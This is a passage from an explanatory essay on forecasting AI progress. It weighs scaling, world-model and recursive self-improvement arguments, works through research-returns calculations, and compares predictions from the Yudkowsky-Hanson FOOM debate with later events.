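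Progress since then has mostly favoured the possibilities he thought less likely, and deep learning did not slow down in the way he feared. He considered it somewhat plausible that existing algorithms would do much better on these problems with 10,000 times more compute. Grok 4 used about 260,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. GPT-3 learned tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and DeepSeek-V4 can work with a million tokens of text. But training still needs many examples, since reinforcement learning can take over a million attempted solutions.

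His estimate of 40 to 50 percent looks low, because a researcher from 2019 could follow a description of DeepSeek-V4 without learning any deep new theory. His estimate of 10 to 20 percent is harder to judge, because it depends on whether a transformer with compressed attention and large-scale reinforcement learning counts as a small variant. Nobody can score either estimate until researchers agree that general AI exists.

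### Scale as a reason to expect more

Gwern draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same simple methods. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which developers need only find an architecture that works at any size and train ever larger networks on varied data. More sophisticated behaviour would then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. In a weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, although they can then scale up each part.

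His reasoning starts from what a language model must learn to reduce its error:

1. Early in training, it learns the frequencies of letters, then words and grammar.
2. Once it has learned these, most of its remaining mistakes involve facts, logic or people's intentions. It might predict, for example, that ice cream will melt in a freezer.
3. It can correct those mistakes only by learning something about the world.
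4. So a model that predicted text as well as a person does would need a person's understanding.

Gwern himself had never found this convincing. The argument is about a model with a very low error, and it doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Reaching that error might take more text than exists, or the model might go on memorising facts without learning to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3's loss kept falling and new abilities appeared.

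He calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. His formula lets the loss fall without limit, but the Chinchilla fits put the lowest achievable loss for their text at roughly 1.7 to 1.8, so much of the improvement he hoped for may not be available. He also said he didn't know which abilities a lower loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did. The scaling hypothesis therefore predicts more abilities, but not which ones or when they will appear.

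He was more specific about what developers might build, asking whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards models 100 times larger, trained on images and video as well as text, and used as the basis for agents that learn thousands of tasks such as coding. In October 2025, he added a note that this had roughly happened. But those agents also depend on reinforcement learning, so they don't show what scaling up prediction alone would have achieved.

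A sceptical essay written after GPT-3, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. That forecast has done badly. Later models have solved olympiad problems and written code that passed automatic checks, and sounding right is not enough to pass them. Defenders of the essay could reply that it concerned models trained only to predict text.

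Nathan Lambert makes a better objection in *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects. In his experience, researchers make models good at a task by concentrating on it, and models rarely gain abilities by accident. Laboratories pay up to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to a popular benchmark. If he is right, a score that rises from 5 to 90 percent in a year may reflect a decision to work on that benchmark, and scale will bring fewer abilities that nobody aimed for. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples is a clear exception.

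### The case for a new approach

Yann LeCun, who designed the digit-reading networks of the 1990s, thinks developers are scaling up the wrong kind of system. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. These models predict what will happen in an environment and how actions would change it. MuZero learned one for board games, but LeCun wants systems that learn the physical laws and causes of everyday life.

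IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report on Yann LeCun's remarks in Seoul that October, summarises his reasons. Language models do well at coding and mathematics because those tasks involve predictable sequences, but most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere without human help.

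He supported this with a calculation in an interview described in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, so the upper figure gives:

30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

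A small child has therefore seen about as much raw data as there is in the text used to train the largest models. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The totals are similar, but bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can gain. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is a condensed record of what people know. People who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else without any of this visual data, though they learn about the physical world through their other senses. LeCun's conclusion also covers only text. Developers already train models on images and through reinforcement learning, and they could add far more video. His case that they need a new approach therefore depends on his other claim, that methods which work for predictable sequences will fail in an unpredictable world. Slow progress in robotics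 and driving gives that claim some support.

According to the same report, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the related argument that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that AI should be able to run physical simulations before it writes equations or code.

This position supports step 5 less than it might seem to. If LeCun is right, present methods may level off before they match people. Progress would then depend on a new insight, which could come at any time, and developers could apply it immediately with the enormous amount of compute they already own. That would make a sudden jump more likely than if familiar methods kept improving.

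### When AI does the research

Other researchers expect the past relation between inputs and progress to break down because AI will improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, separates three ideas that people often confuse:

- AI can automate research when it makes improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost.
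- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.
- In an intelligence explosion, the model's measure of capability reaches infinity in a finite time.

Automating research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI researchers improve. The usual measure of this is the returns to research, r. As Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's newsletter, doubling all the research effort made so far multiplies the efficiency of methods by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

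Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and can do twice as much each month whenever efficiency doubles. The table shows how many months each successive doubling would take if the first took a year.

| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

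With r at 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the one before, but research is only twice as fast, so it takes twice as long. With r at 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much effort, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. The times in the bottom row add up to at most 41 months, however many doublings we include. No real process could keep doubling like that forever, but one could go a long way before reaching physical limits.

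Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Ho. Cunningham and colleagues show that when methods improve at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year:

log 3 / log 3 = 1

Ho's own guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, that would give:

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1

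### Why scale could hold it back

These calculations attribute every gain in efficiency to research effort. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much of the gain came from running a few inventions, mainly the transformer, with more and more compute. AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would not get that part of the gain. If it made up half of the total on a log scale, the estimates of r above would fall to 0.5 and about 1.05.

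Ho replies that AI researchers might find methods that work equally well at every scale, or methods whose advantage grows so steeply with scale that modest amounts of compute are enough. They might also make progress through better data, such as more realistic tasks for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on scale. He thinks such discoveries are probably difficult, since otherwise people would have made them already. Experiments also need compute. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

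Ho thinks an intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before he considered scale-dependence, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within one year.

### The evidence in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly by multiplying three numbers: the returns to research, the increase in research productivity from more capable AI, and the increase in AI capability from more efficient methods. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

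They set the returns to research at 1. For the effect of efficiency on capability they use 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Each additional point on the index must then raise research productivity by about 15 percent:

1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has actually added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared:

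1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but appear to be strengthening.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rates of growth. With Ho's tenfold yearly improvement in efficiency, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the required increase would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort also grew tenfold a year, the required increase would return to 15 percent.

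The 9 percent is also uncertain because it relies on people's reports about their own work. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 times.

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either, because the company was also buying much more compute.

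An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that part's use to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55. If AI cuts it to a thousandth, the total falls only to about 50, so progress stalls at a twofold gain until someone improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at optimising algorithms but not at most economically valuable work.

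Lambert expects this kind of obstacle. He argues that AI research depends on intuition about messy data and on lucky finds. His team once added a small instruction-following dataset and found that it also improved mathematics and reasoning. He thinks AI can speed up coding and the search for lower error, but that these did not lead people to train GPT-3 or o1.

A reader who expects rapid acceleration replied that *AI 2027* already allows for this. In that scenario, superhuman coders speed up research only about fivefold. People working without help would need another five years to build AI that also has the judgement of the best researchers, or one year at five times the speed. A company could then run 200,000 copies at 40 times human speed, equivalent to 8 million researchers. The reader estimated that the coders' speedup would be closer to threefold, which would extend the one year to 20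 months.

Both sides accept that judgement matters but disagree about whether AI will acquire it within a few years, and the growth of compute and data does not settle the question.

### The Yudkowsky and Hanson debate

A debate that began in 2008 shows how much people can disagree about what the record supports. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thought an AI might one day improve itself from ordinary to overwhelming ability within weeks or even hours. The economist Robin Hanson expected improvement to spread across many systems and firms. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected their exchanges. Ten years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared their predictions with events.

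| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, lead to capable AI? | Almost certainly not | It was promising | Language models surpassed it without using it |
| Which would come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| Would AI systems share designs and knowledge easily? | No | Yes, as designs became more alike | Designs converged, but readers dispute how easily systems share knowledge |
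| Would AI need huge amounts of compute? | No, a 2008 desktop might run a human-level mind | Compute would matter a lot | Leading systems use vastly more |
| Would AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Mostly not | Yes | AlphaGo Zero did without human games, but language models learn from human text |
| How many insights would it take? | About ten, perhaps one or two | Thousands of small ones | Still disputed |

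The comparison is about whose followers would have been less surprised by events, and it slightly favours Hanson, mainly because of compute. Other readers of the same record preferred Yudkowsky. One argued that researchers in 2008 would still have needed to invent the transformer if they had been sent modern chips, but might have gone far with their own chips if they had been sent the transformer paper instead. Weighing the chips against the paper is the same problem as dividing credit between compute and methods when the gains require both.

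The number of insights is just as hard to judge, because the predictions were vague enough for each side to count later events in its favour. Training of a small GPT-2 model sped up through 21 separate changes, which fits Hanson's view. But in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the logarithmic efficiency gain, which fits Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky later said he had argued that simple architectures would generalise widely, and that GPT-3 went even further in that direction. The comparison found no clear statement of that argument in the debate.

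Even if Hanson won the dispute, that would give step 5 little support, because both men expected an economy with machine intelligence to grow much faster than today's. They disagreed about whether one system or many would drive that growth.

### Current timelines

Predictions of when general AI will arrive vary as widely as these arguments. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI”*, a Vietnamese report from around the start of December 2026, says that Meta's head of AI expected superintelligence to surpass people in a little over a year, and that Elon Musk had recently made a similar forecast. Both lead efforts to build it, so they have an interest in people believing it is near. LeCun rejects such claims for systems that learn only from text.

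Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model originally gave a median date of around 2050, and Ho says her most recent estimate is probably in the 2030s. Half of the participants in Epoch AI's survey chose 2030 or earlier. Some of the spread comes from people defining general AI and superintelligence differently. Besides the growth in compute, each date depends on a judgement about how much ability that growth will bring and whether AI will speed up research.

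### What would favour each position

The positions overlap, and more than one could turn out to be right. But they lead us to expect different things.

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress accumulates without jumps (Gleave) | Each leading system is only somewhat better than several recent ones | One system far surpasses its predecessors on most tests with similar inputs |
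| Scale brings more abilities (Gwern) | Larger models with an unchanged recipe gain abilities that nobody trained them for | Loss falls as predicted, but new abilities come only from new methods or targeted data |
| AI needs a new approach (LeCun) | World models learn physical tasks from little practice while systems built on language models do not | A system built on a language model learns to drive in an unfamiliar city after a few hours of practice |
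| AI research accelerates itself | Progress keeps speeding up while compute and staff stay the same | AI does most of the research, but progress slows when compute stops growing |

Companies rarely hold their compute and staff constant, so the last row is difficult for outsiders to test. Lambert suggests watching how companies divide their compute between research and customers. He argues that if a little more research compute brought much faster progress, companies would make serving customers a far lower priority.

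Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their methods improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A company could also give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, but it could more cheaply ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
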